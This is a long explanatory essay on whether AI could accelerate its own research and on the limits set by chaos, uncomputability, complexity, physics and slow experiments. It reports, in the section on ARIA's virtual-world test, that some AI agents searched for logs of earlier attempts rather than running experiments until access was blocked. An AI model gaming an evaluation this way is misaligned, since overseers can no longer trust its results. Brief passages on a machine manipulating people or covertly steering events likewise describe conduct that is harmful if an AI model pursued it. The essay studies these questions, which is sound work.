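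The capability estimate looks less certain than its central value suggests. It assumes that METR's tasks resemble AI research and that AI can do every task up to its time horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds only half the time. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing needed for experiments, so a shortage of it might prevent an explosion that his model predicts. But he makes no separate allowance for an AI with better judgement than any human about what to research, which could make progress much faster than he assumes.

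### What the laboratories report

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. To get this figure, Anthropic divided its work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. The company has published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

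The share of work AI does is also different from the resulting gain in speed. If AI did 26% of the work without taking any staff time, and the staff moved to the remaining 74%, output would rise by about 35%. That would be a large gain for a company, but far from an explosion. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, no AI system has yet designed its own successor without human help, and it is not inevitable that one will.

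AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, and the company's engineers were adding about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. In a survey for one of Anthropic's model reports, staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, while technical workers who answered a METR survey estimated 1.4 to 2 times.

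People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI, and afterwards thought it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but self-reports remain weak evidence of how much time they save.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. On his technology blog, Willison (2026) shows an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. His best guess is that the steep rise in late July came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI clearly finds the agents worth paying for, but these figures track spending and computing use, and don't show how much faster its research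 goes.

Tests of the models themselves give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI generally beats people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but often fails at complex debugging. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced staff can complete.

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to work out whether this feedback could sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep speeding up with no more people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By their estimate, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If the return to research is 1, the feedback sustains itself only if those 4.5 points at least double the laboratory's research effort, which requires an increase of roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than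 Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

They then estimate how much each point has raised engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had shown conclusively that AI sped up engineers at all. If AI now makes engineers four times as productive, each point has added about 9%. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points.

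The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the real shortfall may be larger. But 9% is an average, and the latest points may have been worth more than the early ones. If the first eight points brought no gain and the last eight brought all of it, each recent point would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

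In a research note for METR (2026), two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming. Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. Chan's co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic know more than most about current systems, but their employers benefit when people expect rapid progress.

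### What would settle it

The cleanest test would be to keep a laboratory's staff and chips fixed and see whether its software progress kept speeding up as it used each new model in the work. Leading companies are unlikely to do this, because their rivals would overtake them. In practice, staff and chips grow at the same time as the models improve. The number of AI chips in the world more than triples each year, so an acceleration could come from the extra chips instead of from feedback.

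We could still learn a lot from smaller experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and experimental computing. They also want a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If most said that extra researchers alone would hardly help, the compute objection would look much stronger.

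Companies could also publish how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending in the last category, which anyone estimating the feedback would need.

The best evidence for a self-sustaining loop would be a gain of 15% or more per point across several generations of models, along with efficiency growth that sped up more than extra staff and chips could explain. If AI did nearly all the research at a laboratory and progress continued at its old pace, that would be the best evidence against such a loop.

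Even the most favourable result would apply only to the models people had measured, and it wouldn't show how many doublings remain. Thorstad's complaint about the Turing example applies here too.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how a real acceleration could soon end. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI makes that process a thousand times as efficient, the other still uses as much computing as before, so overall efficiency only doubles. Progress would speed up at first and then stall, unless AI learned to improve the other process too.

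Some improvements also have limited room to continue. If a program already runs at half the best possible efficiency, its efficiency can at most double, while other kinds of algorithm have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go. AI probably helps most where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and may help less with inventing new designs. The first strong acceleration might therefore come from the improvements that are easiest to check, and it could end after a twofold gain or continue to a thousandfold one. Early measurements could look the same in both cases.

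## What no intelligence could predict or compute

However long self-improvement lasts, the resulting machines would face limits that no amount of intelligence could remove. Genewein and colleagues list several, mostly without numbers, but some are far tighter than others. One might prevent any mind from predicting a ball's path beyond a dozen bounces, while another would allow computers to become 10^32 times faster. Some of the best-known limits on computing are unproven conjectures, and AI systems may have disproved one of them in late 2026.

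### Twelve bounces

A system is chaotic if small errors in your knowledge of it grow exponentially. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works through an idealised example in which a ball moves without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the ball travels at least L = 5 cm from one disk to the next.

Suppose the ball is off course by a small distance d. Because the disk is curved, the ball meets its surface at an angle that is wrong by at least d/R. Reflection doubles the error in direction, to 2d/R. After another 5 cm of travel, the ball is off course by at least

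(2L/R) × d = 5d

Every bounce therefore multiplies the error by five or more. If the initial error is the width of an atom, 10^−10 metres, after 12 bounces it is at least 5^12 × 10^−10 metres, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the ball might miss the disk. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, because nobody can place a ball more precisely than the width of an atom.

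The exact number is debatable. Heninger appeals to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anything can have both a position and a velocity. For an object as heavy as a steel ball, that principle alone would allow an aim accurate to about 10^−17 metres, although vibrating atoms in the ball's surface would probably keep the aim far less precise than that. The correction hardly matters, because an aim ten million times more precise would add only ten bounces.

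In the same example, a machine could still predict more bounces than a human player. A player who aims to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three, while a machine with atomic precision could predict four times as many.

The same arithmetic applies to any system whose errors grow at a steady rate:

extra time = doubling time × log₂(improvement in measurement)

If errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by about 20 days, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings. Another 20 days requires another thousandfold improvement. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns, and they apply equally to any mind that has to start from measurements.

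### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

In 2023, Heninger and Johnson wrote that after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on past weather for the same place. Meteorologists disagree about how much further ahead forecasts could reach.

Under the simple rule above, forecasts could reach as far ahead as anyone liked, though with ever greater effort. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that their range is limited, because errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow much faster than errors in large storms. In the theory of turbulence he used, each halving of the smallest feature you can measure adds only about 63% as much time as the halving before. If the first adds 3 days, the next adds 1.9 and the one after that 1.2, and the total never passes about 8 days. Lorenz put the limit for the largest weather patterns at a little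 over two weeks. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues reached a similar figure in 2019 with modern simulations, and found that a tenfold reduction in today's measurement errors would extend forecasts by up to five days.

AI weather models, which learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, have reopened the question of whether forecasts can reach beyond two weeks. DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of the measures its developers tested, up to ten days ahead. In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used GraphCast to test the two-week limit. They took forecasts for 2020 and adjusted the starting conditions until the results matched the weather that followed. The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and the forecasts remained useful beyond 30 days.

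Nobody could forecast this way in real time, because the adjustments are calculated from the weather that followed. The experiment tests whether the atmosphere would be predictable for a month if we knew its present state well enough. But some of the adjustments may only have cancelled out GraphCast's errors. When Vonich and Hakim put the same adjusted starting conditions into another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its forecast errors fell by at most 21%, with the largest reduction after four days.

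In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig gave the AI model Pangu-Weather tiny disturbances and saw none of the rapid early growth that physical simulations produce. Taken at face value, this would imply that the weather is predictable without limit. The model behaved much more realistically when the disturbances were as large as today's measurement errors. An AI model can therefore be excellent at forecasting next week's weather and still be a poor guide to how far ahead forecasts could ever reach. The two-week limit remains a well-supported estimate, but it has not been proven. Even if the limit turned out to be a month, next year's weather would still be unpredictable.

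Chaos mostly makes particular events hard to predict, rather than statistical patterns. We can predict that next July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though nobody can predict whether it will rain there on a given day that month. Heninger and Johnson point out that a superintelligence might be better than us at finding these patterns. In some chaotic systems, however, the statistics also change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

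### Steering without predicting

Professional pinball players don't try to predict a long series of bounces. They catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that returns it to them. Heninger sees this as evidence of a ceiling on skill, since the players have to avoid the chaotic part of the table. One reply, in *you can’t predict a game of pinball*, is that control usually means avoiding such situations. Commenters on Heninger and Johnson's article make a similar point about the weather, which people handle partly by preparing for whatever comes.

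Steering can also work while a system stays chaotic. To predict 100 bounces from the launch, you would need an aim about 10^70 times finer than the radius of a disk. If you could nudge the ball after every bounce, you would only have to reduce the error fivefold each time, which is ordinary engineering at a scale of tenths of a millimetre. Chaos can even reduce the force needed for steering, since small pushes have large effects. In the 1980s, NASA engineers used small engine burns and several passes by the Moon to send ISEE-3, a spacecraft built to study the solar wind, to a comet.

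Other commenters reply that the steering has to continue, because a chaotic system stops doing what you wanted once you lose contact with it. An opponent who reacts quickly can also cancel small pushes before they grow. A machine could not start a chain of a thousand chaotic steps today that brings down a government in three years, unless it kept checking and correcting along the way. Those corrections would give people more chances to notice it.

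The essay *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments from chaos would apply equally to humans, who have built cities and won wars despite chaos. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the unpredictability of pinball that a superintelligence would be weak. But it doesn't refute Heninger and Johnson's narrower claim that certain skills have low ceilings.

### Questions that no program can always answer

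Better measurements help at least a little with chaos, but some limits apply to pure reasoning, where there is nothing to measure. The most famous is that no program can always tell whether another program will ever stop. This limit, known as the halting problem, is the one that makes AIXI impossible to build. Turing proved it in 1936, and in modern terms his proof goes like this.

1. Suppose someone has written a perfect checker. It takes any program and any input, and always answers correctly, "stops" or "runs forever".
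2. Use the checker to build a second program, Contrary. When you give Contrary the text of a program, it asks the checker what that program would do with its own text as input.
3. If the checker answers "stops", Contrary runs forever. If the checker answers "runs forever", Contrary stops.
4. Now give Contrary its own text. Whatever the checker answers about Contrary, Contrary does the opposite, so the checker is wrong.

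The proof doesn't depend on how fast or clever the checker is, so it applies to a superintelligence running on any computer we know how to describe, including a quantum one. In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. So no AI could have a general test that sorts every possible successor into safe and unsafe.

The proof rules out a single method that works for all programs. A checker can still give correct results for millions of useful programs and return "don't know" for the others, and engineers can write programs in a style that makes them easy to check. A machine designing its own successor could choose a design whose relevant properties it can prove, if such a design exists and performs well enough.

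Real computers also have finite memory, so a larger computer could in principle determine whether a program running on one will ever stop. Each program must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. But 300 bits of memory have 2^300 possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so this method is often useless in practice.

Even some very small programs are difficult cases. Mathematicians study them with Turing machines, the simplest standard model of a computer. In 2024, an online collaboration proved that a machine with two symbols and five internal states, starting from a blank tape, can run for at most 47,176,870 steps if it stops at all. The proof took decades of work by many people. The maximum for six states is still unknown.

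Kurt Gödel had found a related limit on proof in 1931. If a set of axioms is consistent, rich enough for arithmetic, and can be listed by a program, then some true statement about whole numbers can't be proved from it. A machine could add that statement as a new axiom, but there would then be another true statement it couldn't prove. This rules out omniscience even within mathematics, though it is hard to think of a weapon or a medicine that depends on one of these unprovable statements.

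### Searches that grow too fast

A program could in principle solve many practical problems by trying every possibility, but there are too many to try. A problem with n yes-or-no choices has 2^n combinations. A computer that checked 10^18 combinations a second could cover about 85 choices in a year. A computer a million times faster could cover about 105, because 2^20 is roughly a million.

This arithmetic applies to exhaustive search. A cleverer method might avoid most of the work, and for many important problems nobody has proved that none exists. The central open question is whether P equals NP. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains those for which a program can check evidence for a "yes" answer that quickly. Most experts believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has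 proved it.

Many researchers long relied on a stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of simple conditions on n on-off switches can all be met at once. Under the hypothesis, which Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, even the best method would need about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Hundreds of papers used this assumption to argue that other problems were hard too.

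On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis by finding a faster algorithm. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October, and the company checked it the next day with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Root.cz reports in *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* that the Lean version covers a slightly weaker bound than the paper, but one still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, and the three have warned against treating their participation as certification.

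A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a separate refutation of only 18 pages. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own but that they had used ChatGPT extensively. Two companies and two academics have now reached the same conclusion, which makes it more likely to be right, although the academics began after the companies had announced it.

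If a faster algorithm needed a number of steps that grew as 2^√n instead of 2^n, a budget of 2^60 steps would cover 3,600 choices instead of 60. A millionfold more computing would add 2,800 choices instead of 20. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* uses this growth rate as an illustration and notes that the announced algorithms have different ones. Those algorithms may also be too slow for any problem of a realistic size. In an AFP interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo expects "no immediate consequences for almost all people". NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* adds that the result does not directly break existing encryption.

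The episode is a warning against treating a widely accepted hypothesis as proof of what a superintelligence could not do. In 2025, a sceptic could have cited this hypothesis as a limit on any future machine, and most of the field assumed the same. If the refutations hold, that limit never existed, and AI systems far short of superintelligence helped to show this.

AI may be confirming other limits. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs that VP differs from VNP, a 1979 conjecture about arithmetic. Two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent, illustrate the conjecture. Both combine the same products of entries, but the determinant adds some and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all. Computers calculate determinants quickly, but nobody has found a fast general method for permanents. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic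 předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, the proof would establish that this difference in difficulty is fundamental and not just a failure to find the right method. Anthropic's version has passed three independently written proof checkers, but human experts haven't finished a full review. The result would leave P versus NP open.

OpenAI also claims to have found the exact limit on how efficiently large grids of numbers can be multiplied, which AI systems do constantly. Its proof gives an exponent of 2.25, so doubling the width of the grids multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method taught in schools. If the proof is correct, no intelligence could find a method with a lower exponent in the standard arithmetic model.

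### Good answers without proof

Hardness results usually concern the worst case and the exact answer, and people often need neither. Eurasia Review's main example is a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden. The number of possible routes has almost 99,000 digits. On 18 March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter by more than 69 units, which is less than 0.01% of the length. They needed until May 2004, and the equivalent of 85 years on one computer, to prove that Helsgaun's route was the shortest, but a delivery company could have used it during the fourteen months before that proof.

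Protein structure prediction is a more important case. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. If each link in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, there would be more than 10^47 shapes to try. In the late 1990s, theorists proved for simplified models that finding the shape with the lowest energy is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also solve every problem in NP quickly. These proofs did not rule out a machine that predicts protein shapes well.

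In 2020, AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins, usually placing the backbone to within about the width of an atom. The theorem about finding a chain's lowest-energy shape covers every possible chain, including contrived ones, but natural proteins fold on their own, often in a fraction of a second, because evolution discarded chains that couldn't. AlphaFold also learned from about 170,000 experimentally determined structures, so it didn't have to search from scratch. Biologists want a shape close to the real one and don't need proof that no other shape has lower energy. AlphaFold does much worse on stretches of protein that have no fixed shape, because there is no single right answer.

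Worst-case hardness is therefore weak evidence that a superintelligence would fail at a natural problem with plenty of structure. It is stronger evidence where someone has removed the structure on purpose. Cryptographers choose keys at random so that nothing distinguishes the right one until you try it. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values, and a computer testing 10^18 of them a second would need around ten trillion years to try them all. But nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, and an attacker can also avoid the calculation by stealing the key or tricking its owner.

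### How far physics is from today's machines

Physics sets a minimum on the energy a calculation takes, and maximums on how fast it can run and how much information fits in a given space. Present machines are far from all three limits.

Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing a bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Hans Bremermann argued the next year that a computer of mass m can process at most mc²/h bits a second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. Jacob Bekenstein found in 1981 that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is h divided by 2π.

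The comparisons below use Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when it came out in 2022. It draws about 700 watts and performs roughly 10^15 low-precision operations a second. The comparisons also assume, as a rough guess, that each operation processes and erases a thousand bits.

| Limit | Highest performance physics allows | A present device | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer (energy) | 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit erased at room temperature | About 7 × 10^−16 joules | About 240,000 times |
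| Bremermann (speed) | 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second per kilogram | About 10^18 bits a second | About 10^32 times |
| Bekenstein (storage) | 2.6 × 10^42 bits for one kilogram in a 10 cm radius | 8 × 10^14 bits on a 100-terabyte drive | About 3 × 10^27 times |

If the guess of a thousand bits is off by a factor of ten, so are the first two gaps, but this barely affects the conclusion. Landauer's limit is by far the closest, and the only one that engineers might partly avoid. It applies to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle use less energy. The limit is also lower for a colder computer.

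The other two limits are almost certainly unreachable. A machine could get near Bremermann's limit only by devoting all the energy in its mass to computing, and it would then resemble a nuclear explosion more than a chip. The practical limits on chips, such as the size of atoms and the difficulty of removing heat, are much lower and much less certain.

Exhaustive search would fail on large problems even at the highest possible speed. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit for as long as the Earth has existed, could process about 10^92 bits. If checking each combination took only one bit, it could cover about 306 yes-or-no choices, compared with the 85 that the ordinary computer described earlier covered in a year. For a problem with a thousand choices, a better method would help far more than any amount of hardware. Chip designers routinely use such methods on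 3-SAT-like problems with hundreds of thousands of switches, which works because those problems are far from the worst case.

### Forecasting people

Power over people would depend more on predicting what they will do than on the physics of computing. Researchers usually test this by asking models and humans for probabilities of future events and giving each forecaster a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

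In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081 on its continuing test, ForecastBench, where lower scores are better. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. That summer, a system from the startup Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament with hundreds of entrants. At the start of 2026, then, AI was a strong forecaster but still behind the best people. Extrapolating from the models' progress, the institute expected them to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. That interval is wide, and a straight line through past scores is a weak basis for predicting anything beyond the date when models match superforecasters.

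Matching the superforecasters would not show how accurate forecasts can get. On questions like Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a candidate with a 70% chance of winning, even a perfect forecaster would have an average Brier score of 0.21. The superforecasters' much lower score means many of their questions were easier to predict than that example. Their score doesn't show how much of the remaining error comes from chance and how much a better forecaster could remove, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about geopolitical forecasting depends on how the error divides between the two.

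People are also hard to predict because they react to predictions, as Solomonoff warned in 1985. If you publicly predict which of two roads someone will take, and they always take the other, your prediction fails for the same reason that Turing's checker fails on Contrary. A secret forecast can still be right, so a machine can avoid this problem by not announcing its predictions.

A crowd can be easier to predict than one contrary person. If a forecast that x% of a town will go to the beach puts some people off, so that 90 − 0.8x percent go, then a forecast of 80% would bring only 26%. But a forecast of 50% would bring 50%, so it would come true even though everyone had heard it. Economists proved in the 1950s that a forecast like this exists whenever small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in behaviour. Finding it requires knowing how people respond, and they may respond differently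 once they notice that someone is using that knowledge.

Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain may protect us further, because it is harder for a machine to manipulate us over a long period if it can't predict our responses. They report that single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but it is unsettled whether this affects the brain as a whole. A commenter on their article replies that people manipulate one another all the time without precise predictions. A salesman doesn't need to know a customer's next thought, only which approaches tend to work. Another commenter concedes that chaos would be mildly reassuring if it meant manipulation wore off without constant contact.

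Chaos might also prevent anyone from simulating your brain accurately enough to predict exactly what you will do next week. Heninger and Johnson think it could make brain emulation much harder, or even impossible, if no simplified model of a neuron is good enough. But another reply is that the brain's useful abilities must have some regular cause, and that a random number generator could supply any unpredictability they need. A machine could therefore think as well as you do without being able to predict you.

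People can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. If a guard chooses between two gates by tossing a coin in secret, an intruder who must pick a gate in advance will guess right half the time, however intelligent it is. Los Angeles airport police have used software since 2007 to randomise their checkpoints for this reason. But randomising only hides which gate is guarded, so it doesn't stop an intruder who can get past the guard at either one.

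## Whether thinking can replace experiments, time and materials

Chaos and computational hardness limit what anyone can work out from the facts they have. But a good enough mind might need surprisingly few facts, and could then invent medicines and machines almost as fast as it could think. If it needed many facts, it would spend much of its time waiting for experiments to finish.

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for needing few experiments in a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*. The average human IQ in the story is 140, and the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit a second. After about a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, which seem to form a picture. Two more pictures follow at ten-year intervals. By the time the third arrives, physicists have worked out that the pictures show objects in a five-dimensional space, and roughly what laws the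 objects obey. To avoid fooling themselves, they show bright students only the first 32 rows of a picture and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The reasoner might not consider it the most likely theory, but it would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". Yudkowsky accepts a limit, since each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability, but he thinks this limit is far above anything people achieve.

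The story illustrates the claim but isn't evidence for it, because Yudkowsky invented the alien universe and could make its laws as easy to discover as he liked. The example of the falling apple is a better test because it depends on the laws of our universe.

### What three frames of an apple contain

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, examined the apple example in 2023 and concluded that the claim is wrong or at least misleading. A little arithmetic shows why. A typical webcam takes 30 frames a second. An apple dropped at the first frame falls about 0.54 cm by the second and another 1.63 cm by the third. The difference between those distances gives the acceleration:

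(0.0163 − 0.0054) m ÷ (1/30 s)² ≈ 9.8 m/s²

Three frames therefore give one measurement of acceleration, which isn't enough to show whether the acceleration is constant.

Many theories predict the same acceleration for a falling apple. Masses might attract each other (as Newton thought), the ground might exert a constant force on everything above it, or the camera might be on a spaceship that is speeding up. The apple might also not be real. titotal shows readers a picture of an apple and one of grass, asks how a superintelligence could deduce relativity from them, and later reveals that both are computer graphics made without any law of gravity.

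Two apples drifting together would give the reasoner direct evidence that masses attract, but the movement is too small for a webcam to detect. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of only about 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons. With nothing else acting on them, each would move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is roughly ten times smaller, apparently because he forgot to divide by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, but it took an experiment designed for the purpose, with balls of about 160 kg, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

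The ordinary rule for updating beliefs shows what happens when two theories fit equally well:

odds after the data = odds before × (probability of the data under theory A ÷ probability under theory B)

If both theories predict the three frames equally well, the last term is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose a program for general relativity is 100 bits longer than one for "things fall at a constant acceleration". Solomonoff induction, the prediction method inside AIXI, would start with odds of about 10^30 to 1 against relativity, and the three frames would not change those odds.

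An image with more pixels doesn't necessarily help anyone work out the laws of physics. An image can contain millions of bits, far more than anyone would need to write those laws down, but few of them have anything to do with gravity. In titotal's example, you would learn no more from a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on in a dark room than from a toy camera in the same conditions.

Yudkowsky may still be right on a literal reading, because Solomonoff induction starts with every computable theory, including one very close to general relativity. titotal takes him to mean that the reasoner would give the theory a decent probability, and only this stronger version would help a machine build anything. The apple might also suggest a first step towards relativity. The accelerating spaceship resembles Einstein's starting idea from 1907, that gravity and steady acceleration feel the same inside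 a closed room. Einstein worked on it for eight more years, and he already knew Newton's laws, the speed of light and the orbit of Mercury.

### What prior knowledge changes

One extra fact can eliminate many theories. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as an apple is, and Newton calculated that it accelerates towards the Earth about 3,600 (60²) times less than the apple does, as his law of gravity predicts. If gravity were the same at every distance, the Moon would accelerate as fast as the apple, and if gravity weakened with the cube of distance, the Moon would accelerate 216,000 times less. The apple's fall alone can't distinguish these theories because gravity hardly changes over a few centimetres.

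A real AI would start with data on the Moon, Cavendish's result and most other published science. titotal accepts that no real system would be as ignorant as the one in the apple example, and that an AI could have used the same experiments to deduce the laws of physics much faster than people did. His only objection is that the AI would still have needed those experiments.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly that defends the power of thought, describes a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of only 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. They could do this only because they had already seen many pictures of him. Someone who had never heard of Napoleon would learn almost nothing from the same portrait. The example suggests that a machine could infer a lot from little new data where science has already collected the background knowledge, but much less where it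 hasn't.

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, reports a test closer to Yudkowsky's story. Researchers built five virtual worlds, each with about five laws unlike ours, and gave AI agents three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours to find the laws. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed experiments and ran them. In the chemistry world, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five laws and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the physics, ecology and genetics worlds, neither model found more than three.

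Textbook science would have misled the agents, so they weren't just repeating it. But the scoring was lenient. ARIA counted each model's best attempt out of three and didn't penalise wrong rules, so a scientist using the results would have to work out which rules to believe. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing new experiments, until the researchers blocked access. The experiments were also simulated, so the agents didn't have to wait for biological processes such as cell division.

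### Kelly's charge of "thinkism"

In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly criticises the belief that you can solve problems just by thinking about them hard enough, which he calls "thinkism". He expects "not much" to happen the day after someone recognises a smarter-than-human AI. Nobody can learn how cells age by reading everything published about them, he argues, because the necessary data doesn't exist yet, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider.

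Kelly underestimates how much can be learned from reading existing research. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of medical papers described blood changes in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, and another set showed that fish oil has the opposite effects on blood. Hardly anyone had connected the two. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial published in 1989 found that it helped some patients tolerate cold. A machine that had read everything might find thousands of such connections. But Swanson's idea still had to be tested in a trial, and it could easily have failed.

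Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science, and hopes it will do so significantly, but he denies that the results will be instant. His objection partly applies to Yudkowsky's story too. The humans in the story think vastly faster than the aliens, and their escape into the aliens' world takes half a billion years of human time but only three alien days. But they still need alien laboratories to make proteins and an alien who agrees to mix the vials.

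### How one slow step limits the rest

Suppose a job takes 100 days, and a machine can do 90 days' worth of it 100 times faster. That part now takes 0.9 days. The other ten days stay as they were, so the whole job takes 10.9 days and is about 9 times faster. Even a machine a million times faster couldn't beat the tenfold ceiling in Thorstad's example of an algorithm, because the other ten days would remain. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. In general,

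speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the job that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets.

After the first improvement, it makes sense to work on the slow part. Halving its ten days cuts the whole job to 5.9 days, which is 17 times faster than at the start. Making the fast part a million times faster would save far less time. Amodei expects AI to work around its other limits in much the same way.

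Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) extends the calculation to a whole research budget. (Charles Jones, whose theory underlies many of the growth models, is a different economist.) In his main example, a third of the money goes on machines and two-thirds on people, and a slow task holds up the rest. If machines became infinitely good at everything they now do, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. Removing a third of the delay makes research 1.5 times as fast, and the money saved pays for 1.5 times as much of everything else, which gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

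| What machines do infinitely well | Share of the original work that still takes time | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the tasks that machines do now | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All of the tasks that machines do now | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| All of those and a quarter of what people do | 1/2 | 4 times |
| All of those and 90% of what people do | 1/15 | 225 times |

Automating the first 25% of human work adds little, while going from 25% to 90% adds an enormous amount. Jones uses a tenfold acceleration as his threshold for "transformative" AI. In this example, even infinitely capable machines would have to take over about 53% of human research tasks to reach it.

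The bottom row is optimistic because machines' current tasks include those of microscopes, telescopes and colliders, which better software can't make infinitely productive. The model also assumes that money can speed up the remaining tasks. This is often true, since a second laboratory can run a second set of experiments, but doubling the budget won't make a one-year trial finish in six months. The simple ten-day calculation is a better guide for a step like that.

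The answer also depends on how easily one input can replace another. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* models AI research with a fixed supply of chips and unlimited thinking. If thinking is a poor substitute for chips, progress at most doubles in speed. If it is a better substitute, progress becomes about 100 times faster. The article cites economic estimates that cover this whole range, so the ceiling from such a model depends mostly on which estimate is chosen.

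### Fewer, better and faster experiments

*Think Twice* lists four ways a better mind could get around Kelly's objection: running experiments faster, running them more efficiently, running many at once, and choosing more useful ones. It suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn.

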